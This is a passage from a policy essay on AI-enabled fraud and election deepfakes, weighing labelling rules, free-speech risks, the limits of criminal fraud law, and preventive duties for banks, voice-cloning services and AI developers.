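Labels may be more useful in politics than against fraud, since parties, broadcasters and platforms have reputations to protect and may follow labelling rules. But rules on political speech carry a risk that fraud rules mostly avoid, because an official who can order the removal of a "misleading" video may also remove satire or justified criticism. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes because it probably restricted constitutionally protected speech. China's labelling system operates in a country where the state censors political speech, and police could use the records that help them trace fraudsters to find critics too.

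Political arguments can also hold up fraud policy when a plan treats fraud and political misinformation together. People can disagree about the American plan to remove misinformation from NIST's risk framework and still agree that a stranger should not be able to imitate a finance director and steal €48,000. Separate provisions would let a government act on fraud without first settling what counts as political misinformation.

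### Does existing fraud law cover the gap?

Critics point out that AI strategies contain little about phishing or cloned voices. One reply is that fraud is already illegal, whatever tool the criminal uses. The Trump administration takes a similar view of AI law more generally. Its March 2026 proposals would let states keep their general fraud laws but stop them from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be legal without AI.

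The reply is right about criminal liability, because a new offence of "AI fraud" would add little to wire fraud law. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the criminal used AI, which may be difficult and doesn't matter to the victim. The best protections against fraud in Britain, Singapore and Australia don't mention AI, so a country can protect people well even if its AI strategy is weak on fraud.

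The case for relying on criminal law is much less convincing for prevention. Laws against fraud do not specify when a bank should delay a payment or who must refund the victim. Separate rules have to cover this, and a national strategy could at least name the ministry responsible for them. The United States has strong criminal law on fraud but no general right to a refund for people whom a criminal tricks into approving a bank transfer.

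General fraud law also leaves open some questions about AI companies. A government could require voice-cloning services to check that the speaker has agreed, and payment agents to stop when an account name does not match the intended payee's. It could also test whether chatbots refuse openly malicious requests for phishing emails. Britain's AI Security Institute could do some of this testing, but could not make developers fix the problems it finds.

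The March proposal to stop states penalising developers for other people's crimes is defensible, because a general-purpose developer cannot prevent every misuse and a criminal can switch to an open model. That argument is weaker for a company that sells realistic voice clones without any consent check. Congress could protect developers that take specified precautions and leave the others liable.
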